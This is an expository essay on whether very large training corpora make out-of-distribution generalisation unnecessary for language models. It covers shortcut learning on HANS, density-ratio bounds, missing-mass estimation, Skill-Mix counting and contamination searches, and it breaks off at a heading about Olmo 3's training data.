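# Large training corpora and the need for out-of-distribution generalisation in language models

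## The claim that most uses are close to the training data

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, called its training corpus. People then give the model their own text, such as questions, letters or computer code. Generalisation is the ability to do well on these inputs even though they differ from the examples in the corpus. For most of the history of natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language), researchers assumed that a good model must generalise a lot. Some now doubt this because corpora have grown so large. If a corpus already contains examples close to nearly every sort of request that people make in English, a model may seldom need to generalise far beyond them.

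In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) proposed a scheme for classifying studies of generalisation. In the limitations section of the preprint, they note that their work assumes strong generalisation skills are crucial for language models, and say they generally believe this. They then present what they call a provocation, the claim that for models trained on extremely large English data sets, "the vast majority of application scenarios is close to i.i.d.", and complex forms of generalisation are therefore unnecessary. I.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed", and here means that the inputs a model receives in use look like a fresh draw from the source of its training data. Hupkes and colleagues decline to judge whether or when the claim holds, and ask only that researchers who rely on it say so and explain why.

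Hupkes and colleagues posted the first version of the preprint in October 2022, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work as an Analysis article in 2023, and a fourth version of the preprint followed in January 2024. The wording above comes from the preprint. A differently arranged draft puts the passage under its own heading, "Is generalisation always necessary?", and refers to "more complex forms" of generalisation where the preprint has "complex forms". The word "more" helps because it implies that models need some simpler form in any case. Neither draft supports the claim with data or a citation, so it starts out as a hypothesis.

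### Training data, test data and distribution shift

Developers train current language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text from the corpus, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times. In post-training, they adjust the same model with example answers, human feedback or rewards, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a document. Around 2019, researchers commonly used a narrower second stage, fine-tuning a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.

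Researchers traditionally test a model by splitting their data at random. With 10,000 labelled reviews, they might train on 9,000 and hold back 1,000 for testing. The held-back reviews are new to the model but don't differ systematically from the rest. This is called i.i.d. evaluation, and models came to score very well on it. Hupkes and colleagues report that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, were between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 and passed 90 less than a year later.

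The same idea has a compact form. Write x for an input and y for the correct output. The probability of meeting the pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

where p(x) is how often the input comes up and p(y|x) is how probable each output is given that input. The second factor in effect describes the task. An evaluation is i.i.d. when both factors are the same in the training and the test data. Any difference is a distribution shift, and a test under such a shift is out-of-distribution, or o.o.d. for short. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish shifts by which factor changes.

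Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, someone typing questions on a phone in a moving bus makes more typos than the writers of an exam paper, but the right answers are the same. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar shift by putting single-character typos into the questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. With 5% of the words mistyped, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. Its error rate rose by about half, even though most of its reasoning traces suggest that it detected the typos. Web text also contains misspellings, so the shift is probably in how often they occur and where.

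In label shift, the reverse case, the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs for them change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Others call this concept shift. In full shift, both change at once, as when a company uses a translation system built for English and French on Turkish and German.

Prompting complicates this scheme because the user of a language model writes the task into the input. "Is this mascara review positive?" and "is this software review positive?" are therefore two different x's. Moving from one to the other would have been a label shift for an older classifier, but here it is a change in p(x), or no shift at all if both kinds of question were common in training. For a prompted assistant, the near-i.i.d. claim is mainly about which prompts people write and how often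 anything like them occurred in the training data.

The claim that most uses are close to the training data mentions extremely large English data sets, which describes the pretraining corpus far better than any data used afterwards. A prompt can resemble much of the text in that corpus but differ from the post-training examples. The best-known failure of i.i.d. testing in NLP shows how much can go wrong between pretraining and later training.

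### How high scores lost their credit

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents HANS, a test set for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by following a much simpler rule and answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. With the simpler rule, the model would also answer "entailment" if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge", which would be wrong.

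McCoy and colleagues studied this word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. A model using the first treats a premise as entailing any unbroken run of its own words, so it would infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". A model using the second treats a premise as entailing any complete grammatical unit inside it, so it would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". For each of the three shortcuts, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all, and tested four models trained on MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of inference examples. One of the models was BERT, a pretrained model that was then state of the art.

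All four models scored high on MNLI's own test set. They were almost always right on the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, but where the shortcuts mislead, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while random guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 39% on sentences like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" (which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor") and 0% on examples that swap the subject and object.

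The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MNLI that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so a model using only the shortcut would be right on about 89% of them. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 contain a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation, without learning the intended skill. A random test split has the same proportions, so it rewards the shortcut about as much as the skill.

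An i.i.d. score also doesn't help in choosing between models that generalise differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but between 0.0% and 66.2% on the HANS subject-object swaps.

Researchers still use this pairing of BERT and HANS to test remedies. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scores 84.61% on MNLI and 9.53% on the HANS cases where word overlap misleads. A method that searches for shortcuts and counteracts them raises the second score to 54.34%, though with wide variation between runs, and lowers the MNLI score by less than one point. These results come from a small model fine-tuned on one task, so they can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026, which have seen vastly more text and handle most tasks through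 prompting.

A defender of the near-i.i.d. claim can cite HANS as support. The models did well where the test data matched the training data and badly where they did not, so the remedy is to widen the training data until nearly everything matches. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this on a small scale, and adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. However, a broad pretraining corpus does not guarantee that a model will use what it learned there. BERT had already been pretrained on ordinary English, and they cite evidence that it handles subject-verb agreement well, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. It still did not apply this grammar to HANS after training on MNLI had rewarded the shortcut.

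### The argument set out

The provocation is one sentence long and leaves its steps implicit. Written out, it comes to this:

1. The training corpus covers most of the things that people use a language model for in English.
2. Models do well on inputs that are like their training data.
3. So most uses in English rarely call for complex forms of generalisation.

Decades of i.i.d. benchmarks support the second premise, that models do well on inputs like their training data. The first premise, that the corpus covers most uses, is an empirical claim, and the passage gives no evidence for it. The argument also has a gap, because "covers" in the first premise and "like" in the second may not mean the same thing. A corpus with a few hundred examples of a construction covers it in a sense, but as results on MNLI show, that may be too few for a model to learn it.

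The qualifiers in the wording also matter. "English" excludes most of the world's languages, and Hupkes and colleagues remark that recent breakthroughs rely on amounts of data that do not exist for the vast majority of them. The claim's phrase "the vast majority" also needs a unit. If the unit is the application, drafting emails counts the same as an obscure legal task, but if it is the message, emails far outnumber everything else. The choice of unit can decide whether the claim is true, and neither count reflects how serious an error is. A system may be unusable because of the one request in ten it gets wrong, even if it serves the other nine perfectly.

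"Close to" is the hardest of the three terms to define. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme records the type of a shift but not its size, although size may substantially affect how hard the problem is, and they call measuring such distances problematic in practice. One candidate measure is the density ratio, the probability of an input in use divided by its probability in the training data. But a small distance can still bring a large drop in accuracy. Suresh and colleagues found that mistyping one word in twenty, a modest change by most standards, lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker open model from Meta, from 66.7% to 51.01%.

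Other researchers start from the opposite assumption. Suresh and colleagues write that training and test data rarely share a distribution outside controlled research. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, call o.o.d. generalisation crucial to deployment and say that the shifts models meet there are much more diverse than any single test set. Tiago Pimentel is an author of both this paper and the survey that contains the provocation. These are opening statements, and neither paper's experiments measure how far real use lies from the training data. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that take a shift for granted without checking it. The near-i.i.d. claim likewise assumes an absence of shift without checking it.

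Boglioni and colleagues tested two families of models, OLMo2 and OPT, on several o.o.d. test sets over the course of fine-tuning. They measured whether performance on one test set correlated with performance on another, controlling for performance on the original task. They found no overall trend, and the correlation between a given pair of test sets could be positive or negative depending on the model. "Complex generalisation" is therefore unlikely to be a single ability that a user either needs or can do without, and a model that passes one o.o.d. test may fail another.

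Even a perfect match between training and use would not remove the need to generalise. The thousand held-back reviews in a random split are new to the model, and a program that had only stored the other nine thousand could not classify them. Hupkes and colleagues accordingly call i.i.d. evaluation a test of within-distribution generalisation. The preprint's passage is imprecise here, moving from the claim that complex forms of generalisation are unnecessary to researchers who believe that their setup "requires no generalisation". Only the first claim is worth defending, since even a request for a letter to a particular landlord about a particular leak calls for a text that is not in the corpus.

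### What "close to the training data" can mean

The claim that language models work within their training distribution may mean any of three things, some of which are much stronger than others.

On the matching reading, the inputs in use have nearly the same probabilities as in the training data. This is what i.i.d. means in statistics, and it is the only reading that lets an average test score carry over to use without further argument. Taken strictly, it is almost certainly false. Hupkes and colleagues mention the view that training and test sets virtually always differ in distribution, but set it aside as useless for classifying experiments. That view is harder to set aside here, because a web corpus consists largely of articles, forum threads and product pages, whereas people send an assistant requests, pasted error messages and half-finished drafts. The matching reading therefore depends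 on the words "close to", which require a measure of distance.

The occurrence reading is the weaker claim that every kind of input people send appears somewhere in the training data, however rarely. This is more plausible for a corpus that includes much of the public web. But even if it is true, some kinds of example can be too rare to shape what a model learns, as the 261 exceptions in MNLI were.

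Whether most uses meet this condition depends on what counts as a kind. If kinds are words, the condition is met almost trivially. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports results for a model of 3.36 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the vocabulary in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 99.99% occurred at least once in the training text, and the model scored 70.20. The same model trained on a different corpus, with the same 99.99% of the vocabulary present, scored 73.65. Knowing that the words occur is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the answers will be right. If kinds are instead whole questions with the same solution, knowing that they occur helps a great deal, but it is not obvious that most uses meet the condition.

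The recombination reading, the loosest, counts an input as in-distribution if it combines things that occur in training, even if the combination itself never does. *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?* (2026), a study of models that estimate the size of database query results, makes a similar point in passing when it says that models handle "unseen" tasks largely by interpolating between observed patterns, not by true extrapolation. The paper cites other work for this claim, and its own experiments concern databases.

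Hardly anything falls outside this definition. Every English sentence recombines known words, every computer program recombines known operations, and a new mathematical proof is built from symbols and inference steps that have appeared many times before. If a model solves a new problem, a believer in the recombination reading can say that the ingredients were all in the corpus, and if it fails, that the problem was outside the distribution after all. A claim that fits both outcomes predicts neither, so explaining a success or failure this way after the event is no evidence for it. For HANS, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen chose only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in all the relevant grammatical patterns, so that nobody could blame failures on unfamiliar material. The test sentences were in-distribution by the recombination standard, yet the models still scored near zero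 on many of them.

A worse problem with the recombination reading is that it supports the argument's first premise but undermines its conclusion. Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as the ability to systematically recombine previously learned elements to map new inputs made from them to the correct output. Researchers have treated this as one of the demanding forms of generalisation for decades. If nearly every use is in-distribution only in the sense that it recombines familiar parts, then nearly every use may require the ability that is supposed to be unnecessary.

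Defining what counts as new before the test avoids this problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) does this with strings of letters. If the training data contain A P P L, then a test on A P P L is in-distribution, a test on P A L P is "compositional" because it has the same letters in a new order, and a test on A P P Y is out-of-distribution because it contains a new letter. Recombination is a separate category, and a result in any of the three can count against a prediction. Even here, whether a letter is new depends on how the data are described, since Y appears in the worked answer of the paper's training example and is new only as part of an input. If the description matters this much with four letters, a claim about a web-scale corpus has to specify its units before anyone can check it.

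## What theory says about coverage

Once someone has chosen the units, every input has a definite probability both in training and in use. Statistical theory then bounds how much worse a model can do in use than on average over its training distribution. The bound is tight if the corpus covers the inputs that occur in use about evenly, but useless if use concentrates on inputs that are rare in the corpus.

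### From the training average to the average in use

Write p_train(x) for the probability of an input x in the training distribution and p_use(x) for its probability in use. Write ℓ(x) for the model's loss on x, a number that is zero for a perfect output and larger for worse ones. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate. The density ratio is

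r(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) changes nothing, so the average loss in use is

Σ p_use(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x) r(x) ℓ(x)

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) relies on the same identity. If no input is more than C times as likely in use as in training, then r(x) is at most C everywhere, and it follows that

average loss in use ≤ C × average loss on the training distribution

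This holds under covariate shift, where the right answer to each input stays the same. It also requires every input in use to have had some chance of occurring in training. Otherwise the ratio is infinite and no C exists.

If a model has an error rate of 0.1% on its training distribution and C is 5, its error rate in use is at most 0.5%. That is a useful guarantee for single questions, but less so when a model acts over many steps, because errors compound. If the model is instead used only on one kind of customs form that accounts for one in a million training documents, each form is a million times as likely in use as in training, so C is 1,000,000. This is true even if the forms in use look exactly like those in the corpus. The bound is then 100,000%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

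A better proof could not restore the guarantee, because a model could get every one of these forms wrong and add only 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate on the training distribution. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound guarantees nothing once C reaches 1,000, so a use that consists of a single type of text gets no guarantee unless that type makes up more than a thousandth of the corpus. Being present in the corpus is therefore a much weaker condition than being close to i.i.d.

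The model may still handle the forms well, since the bound is only an upper limit. If it does, it learned something from other documents that carries over to customs forms, or a few examples were enough. The near-i.i.d. claim was supposed to make this kind of generalisation unnecessary.

Most uses mix common and rare inputs, and a small change to the bound allows for this. Suppose that the training error is 0.1%, that 99% of requests have a density ratio of at most 5, and that the other 1% can have any ratio. The covered requests contribute at most 0.5% to the error rate and the others at most 1%, so the total is at most 1.5%. This version fits the original wording, that the vast majority of uses are close to i.i.d., better than the strict one. Halving the training error only lowers the limit from 1.5% to 1.25%, because most of the limit comes from requests that the corpus does not cover.

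A low C is harder to achieve than it looks when prompts are long. Suppose that each of the 100 words in a prompt is 10% more likely in use than in training, given the words before it. The density ratio of the whole prompt is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. That is far too large for the bound to be useful, even though the two bodies of text would look very similar if compared word by word.

In practice nobody knows the density ratio between a web corpus and the requests people send. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly. Researchers can estimate the ratio for each training example and use it as a weight, which lets them estimate the loss in use without labelled examples from that use. But for the customs forms, a sample of a million training documents would contain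 about one form, with a weight of a million, and the whole estimate would depend on that one form.

Small mistakes in the ratio matter too. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* shows that the resulting mistake in the average loss is at most the largest possible loss times the average mistake in the ratio over the training distribution. An average mistake of 0.01 could therefore move an estimated error rate by up to one percentage point, ten times the 0.1% in the example.

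The bound also applies only to the measured loss, which in pretraining reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text. A model that predicts forum threads well will predict similar threads well, including the wrong answers that people post in them. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee the correct answers that users want, whatever the value of C.

### Training on each document once

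The bound starts from the average loss on the training distribution, which covers all the text the same source could have produced, not just the documents in the corpus. Developers usually can't use the loss on the training documents instead. A model trained on the same 9,000 reviews a hundred times may have memorised their labels, so it does better on them than on new reviews. Researchers call the difference between the two losses the generalisation gap.

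When a model goes through its corpus only once, the gap between training loss and held-out loss nearly disappears, because each document is new to the model when training reaches it. The program computes the loss on each document before adjusting the parameters, so the average over many documents estimates the held-out loss at the same stage of training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Coverage Principle* that compute-optimal training, which aims for the lowest loss on a fixed computing budget, typically makes one pass over the corpus or less. The two losses do not match exactly when the corpus contains copies, or semantic duplicates that teach the same thing in other words, because the model then sees some material more than once.

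Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, built an account of generalisation around one-pass training. They compare a "Real World", where a model goes over a limited data set many times, with an "Ideal World", where the same model trains for the same number of steps but gets fresh examples at every step. The test error in the Real World is then the sum of two parts:

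Real World test error = Ideal World test error + the difference between the two worlds

They claim that the difference is small in realistic settings until the Real World model has almost completely fitted its training data. The usual data sets were too small to test this, so they generated 6 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. Real World models made up to 100 passes over 50,000 of these images, while Ideal World models made a single pass over as many as 5 million. Their test errors (measured by how much probability the model gives to wrong labels) were very similar, although the Ideal World models had trained on up to a hundred times as many different images. Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the two errors were often within 3% of each other.

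These experiments are all on image classification. Nakkiran and colleagues say that the language models GPT-3 and T5 are too small to fit their huge training sets exactly, and they expect any model trained on a billion or more samples to have a small generalisation gap. They are extrapolating from images to text, but their view agrees with the reasoning about single passes above, which applies to both.

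If the loss on new documents is about the same as the loss on training documents, the model hasn't merely memorised its corpus, which a defender of the near-i.i.d. claim might find encouraging. But the new documents come from the same source as the old ones, so the comparison measures the average loss on the training distribution, which is one factor in the bound, but not C, the other factor. A model could predict next month's web pages as well as last month's and still do badly on requests that look like neither.

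### How often a request is of a new type

A collection of requests can itself be used to estimate how much of the use it misses. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Statisticians call the probability that the next ball has a colour not yet drawn the missing mass. Using each colour's share of the balls drawn so far as its probability doesn't help, because those shares add up to 100% and leave nothing for the unseen colours.

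I. J. Good published a better estimate in 1953, and it is known as the Good–Turing estimate because he developed it from an idea of Alan Turing's:

probability that the next item is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / size of the sample

A log of a million requests shows why. If we remove one request, its type is missing from the other 999,999 exactly when that type occurs only once in the log. So the share of requests that would have been new, given all the others, is the number of types seen once divided by a million. If 120,000 types occur once, the probability that the next request is of a new type is about 12%.

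With a sample this large, chance is a minor concern. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that the bias of the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound of e^(−ε²n) on the probability that, with n independent items, the missing mass itself exceeds its expected value by ε or more. For a million requests, the probability of an excess of at least 0.3 percentage points is therefore at most e^(−9), or about one in 8,000.

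The estimate depends far more on how types are defined than on chance, just as the occurrence reading depended on the choice of kinds. If two requests count as the same type only when they match letter for letter, almost every long request in the log occurs only once and the estimate approaches 100%. The estimate approaches zero if types are broad topics such as cooking and tax.

The estimate also applies only to the source of the sample. An estimate from a log of requests gives the chance that the next request is of a type missing from the log, but that type may be common in the training corpus. An estimate from the corpus gives the chance that the next web page is of a new type, which has the same problem as the held-out loss. To find out how much of a use the corpus misses, a researcher has to take requests and look for their types in the corpus. The Good–Turing estimate is still useful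 for that, because it indicates how much the researcher's own sample of requests leaves out.

A model can also succeed on types of request it hasn't seen. If a developer trained a model on only those million requests, the bound would give no guarantee for the 12% of future requests that are of new types, and the model's performance on them would depend on how well it generalised.

### Counting combinations

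The number of types grows very quickly when a request combines several things. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8 trillion different sets of five. A corpus of 50 billion sentences, each showing a different set of five skills, would contain only about 0.6% of them. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of counting to test whether models can combine skills in ways that their training data do not contain.

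The test uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). All have a Wikipedia entry or listing, so they should have appeared in any language model's training data. The test also uses 100 topics that are uncommon in print but not obscure, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. For each item, k skills and one topic are drawn at random, and the model must write a short text on the topic that illustrates all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. An answer earns full marks if it shows every skill, stays on the topic, makes sense and keeps to the length limit.

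GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, earned full marks in at least one of three attempts on 94% of the combinations of two skills and 36% of the combinations of five, as graded by GPT-4 itself. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, did so on 28% of the combinations of two skills and 2% of the combinations of three. Yu and colleagues then made the test stricter by giving no credit for skills that the text mentions by name and by excluding combinations with any of the 17 skills that occur in at least 5% of passages in RedPajama, a large public training corpus.

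To show that some of the successful combinations were new, they estimated how often the corpus would contain each one by chance. They had GPT-4 judge thousands of random passages and concluded that a remaining skill occurs in at most 1.44% of passages on average and a topic in at most 0.22%. RedPajama contains at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages with a given combination is at most

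0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50 billion

The table compares GPT-4's scores with this number. The value for four skills comes from the same formula, but Yu and colleagues base their claim on five and six skills.

| Skills combined | GPT-4, original test | GPT-4, strict test | Expected passages per combination, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 |

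With four skills, the corpus could contain every combination several times over, so the high score is not evidence that GPT-4 combined skills in new ways. With five, the corpus contains at most 7% of the combinations, while GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in the corpus, 5 of those 12 percentage points would be new combinations. Yu and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that more than a third of the successes combine skills and topics that never occurred together in training. With six skills, nearly all of the successes are new by the same arithmetic. Yu and colleagues found no similar evidence for any other model they tested.

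A small error could overturn the result for five skills. If the strict test uses the original 100 combinations, only about 39 of them should be free of common skills, and 12% of 39 is about five successes. With one fewer, the claim that a third are new would be borderline. The result also depends on the size of GPT-4's training corpus. OpenAI has not published the training data, so Yu and colleagues used RedPajama instead. If the real corpus was twice as large, the argument for five skills fails. The argument for six would still hold with a corpus about 50 times as large, though it rests on even fewer successes.

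The assumption of independence is harder to check. Yu and colleagues verified it only for pairs of skills, because larger sets require much more computation. Skills may well cluster, since an essay on rhetoric might illustrate six fallacies on one page, and a speech that uses one device often uses several. Clustering would make some combinations much more common than the formula predicts. Choosing the topic at random limits this effect, because a text that illustrates six fallacies is unlikely to be about a randomly chosen topic such as beekeeping.

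Grading adds some uncertainty too. Yu and colleagues spot-checked GPT-4's marks and asked five language researchers to grade the same answers. The researchers differed from each other about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average.

The scores are from 2023, and testing 2026 models would require new estimates. Yu and colleagues had preliminary results suggesting that fine-tuning on model-written answers raises Skill-Mix scores, so they published only a tenth of their skills and topics. A current model that does well may have trained on similar exercises. Because training corpora are also larger now, each test item must combine more skills, or rarer ones, before a counting argument can show that a model combined skills in ways it had not seen in training.

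If the argument for six skills holds, GPT-4 could combine familiar parts in sets it had not seen, as the recombination reading of "close to the training data" requires. That counts against the idea that models only reproduce their corpus, but it isn't evidence that people need this ability from them. Yu and colleagues drew their combinations at random, which is not how people choose what to ask for. If nine requests in ten fall within a few thousand familiar combinations, a corpus could cover those well while missing nearly all of the 8 trillion. Counting the possible combinations shows that a corpus cannot contain them all, but only data on real requests can show how many of the missing ones people ask for.

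### Equal loss and different behaviour

Some inputs are so improbable in training that a model's behaviour on them hardly affects its average loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a low test loss therefore can't explain some of the most useful abilities of language models. Even with unlimited data, two models can have the same loss on the training distribution and behave differently elsewhere. Statisticians call this behaviour non-identifiable, because the data cannot determine which model is right.

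Their main example is a tiny artificial language. Every sentence in it consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" or "aaabbb". Two rules define it:

- the numbers of a's and b's are equal;
- an a never follows a b.

The prompt "abaa" breaks the rule about order, so no continuation can turn it into a correct sentence, and its probability in the training data is zero. A model can still follow the rule about numbers by adding "bb", which makes three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues call this rule extrapolation. The training loss doesn't depend on whether the model does this, because the loss is an average over sentences from the language and none of them begins with "abaa".

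They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on this language and tested it on eight-letter prompts that break the rule about order. They also trained two variants with an extra loss term, which uses additional examples that continue rule-breaking prompts. The continuations balance the letters in one variant's examples and leave them unbalanced in the other's.

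| Training | Loss on held-out sentences | Continuations with equal numbers of a's and b's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With unbalanced examples added | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With balanced examples added | 0.0199 | 83% |

The models have nearly the same held-out loss, but their behaviour ranges from never following the rule to usually following it, so a developer who looked only at the loss could not tell them apart. The result for ordinary training is an average over 20 runs with different random starting points, and individual runs ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%. The 100 copies of BERT also had nearly the same score on their own task but generalised very differently on HANS. Here, though, the training sentences contain no misleading pattern that could account for the difference.

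The ordinary model's 43.7% also needs an explanation, since an untrained network scored zero and the loss did not reward any improvement on that. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, tendencies in the network's design and training procedure that favour some solutions over others with the same loss. A model may therefore behave sensibly far outside its training data, but coverage is not the cause, and a good test score does not guarantee it.

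Reizinger and colleagues give a second case that holds even if no prompt has a probability of exactly zero on the real web. It concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They start from a simplified model of training text in which earlier researchers had proved that this ability appears. They then change the distribution by swapping the order of the two most probable answers, but only for prompts that consist of a long list of examples. The changed distribution gives the wrong answer to all of these prompts, so it has lost the ability.

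The change raises the average loss by at most about 0.7 times the total probability of the altered prompts, which shrinks exponentially as the list of examples gets longer. If the altered prompts make up a millionth of the training distribution, the average loss rises by less than a millionth, which no ordinary evaluation would detect. In the customs forms example, total failure on a millionth of the documents likewise had little effect on the average.

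The proof only shows that such a model is possible. Reizinger and colleagues constructed it by hand, and they point out that real language models do learn in context. Ordinary training may seldom produce such a model. But anyone who uses this to defend the near-i.i.d. claim has to appeal to how networks generalise beyond the probable inputs, not just to low loss on a very large corpus.

### Coverage of good answers

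So far, coverage has referred to the inputs that people send. Chen and colleagues instead say that a pretrained model covers a task if it assigns enough probability to good responses. They explain why pretraining makes later stages work, for methods that need a good response to appear among a model's attempts.

The simplest such method is Best-of-N, where the model produces N responses to a prompt and a scoring rule picks the best one. This can only work if a good response turns up among the N. If the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, ten attempts will almost certainly miss it, while several thousand will almost certainly include it. To measure this, Chen and colleagues define a coverage profile. Take a prompt x, and a response y drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. The profile is

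Cov_N = probability that p_data(y|x) / p_model(y|x) is at least N

This is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the data do, so a low value is good, despite the name. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, a low value is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed, provided that the data distribution contains good responses to the task. For example, if the data distribution gives a correct response 10% of the time, and the model makes 1% of responses at least N/10 times less likely than the data do, Best-of-N falls short by about 10%.

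The usual training loss is a poor guide to this quantity because it tracks the average logarithm of the same ratio, and a few responses to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate that average. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt that has two possible responses, one of them very rare. If the rare response has a probability of one in 10,000 and the training set has 5,000 examples, it will probably never appear, and a model that copies the observed frequencies will give it a probability of zero. The average log ratio is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.0001, because the rare response occurs only once in 10,000 times.

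Long responses cause a similar problem because small errors in predicting each word add up. The average log ratio of the whole response therefore grows with its length, even if the model is equally good at every word. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile can avoid this growth and that it improves faster with more data than the usual loss does, which they call the coverage principle. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the average log ratio kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of whether any of N attempts would succeed.

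This gives some support to the view that rare material in a corpus is enough. If pretraining leaves a good response with a probability of one in a hundred, a few hundred attempts and a reliable way to check them can find it, and reinforcement learning may then make it common. But rarer responses take more attempts, and a reliable check is easier to get for a program with tests than for legal advice. In the example of the two responses, the model also fails every time for someone who needs the rare one, however good its coverage profile looks.

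The theory can't serve as evidence that a corpus covers what people ask, because Chen and colleagues assume that the training data cover the tasks of interest. They write that there is little hope of a good result otherwise. They also assume that prompts have the same distribution in pretraining and post-training. They note that dropping this second assumption is straightforward but introduces "an additional coverage or distribution shift coefficient" for the mismatch between the two distributions. That coefficient plays the same role as C in the bound for the customs forms, and its size depends on what people send to a model.

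## Searching training corpora for test material

Most requests that people send to a model are private, but benchmark questions are public, so researchers studying what a corpus contains have mostly searched it for test questions. If they find one, or its equivalent, they call the test contaminated, because a model could score well by remembering the answer. Finding a match also supports the occurrence reading of "close to the training data", since it means that this kind of input appeared in training.

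### From matching words to matching meaning

The simplest search compares strings of words, which researchers call n-grams, where n is the number of words. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that a test item shared with the training text. A program cuts each test item into all its 13-word runs (a 40-word question has 28) and looks each one up in the corpus. The length is a compromise. Short runs give false alarms because unrelated documents often share phrases such as "at the end of", but a search for 13-word runs misses a copy of a question in which someone has changed every twelfth word.

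String matching also misses questions that someone has reworded, translated or moved into another programming language. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In one of their examples, the test item asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the corpus contains a one-line function in C for the same purpose. The two have almost no text in common. (The C function is also wrong. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns three quarters of the volume.)

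To find such pairs, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if the vectors u and v point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A computer can rank millions of training texts by their similarity to a test item in this way. A high rank may only mean that two texts share a topic, though, so a language model then reads the best candidates and judges whether each is really a duplicate.

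*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about 5 million possible pairs, using exact matching, a search for near-copies and a judgement of similarity in meaning. A pretraining corpus of trillions of words has far too many pairs for a judge to read, so the outcome depends on which pairs are selected for the judge.

### What a search of Olmo 3's training data found

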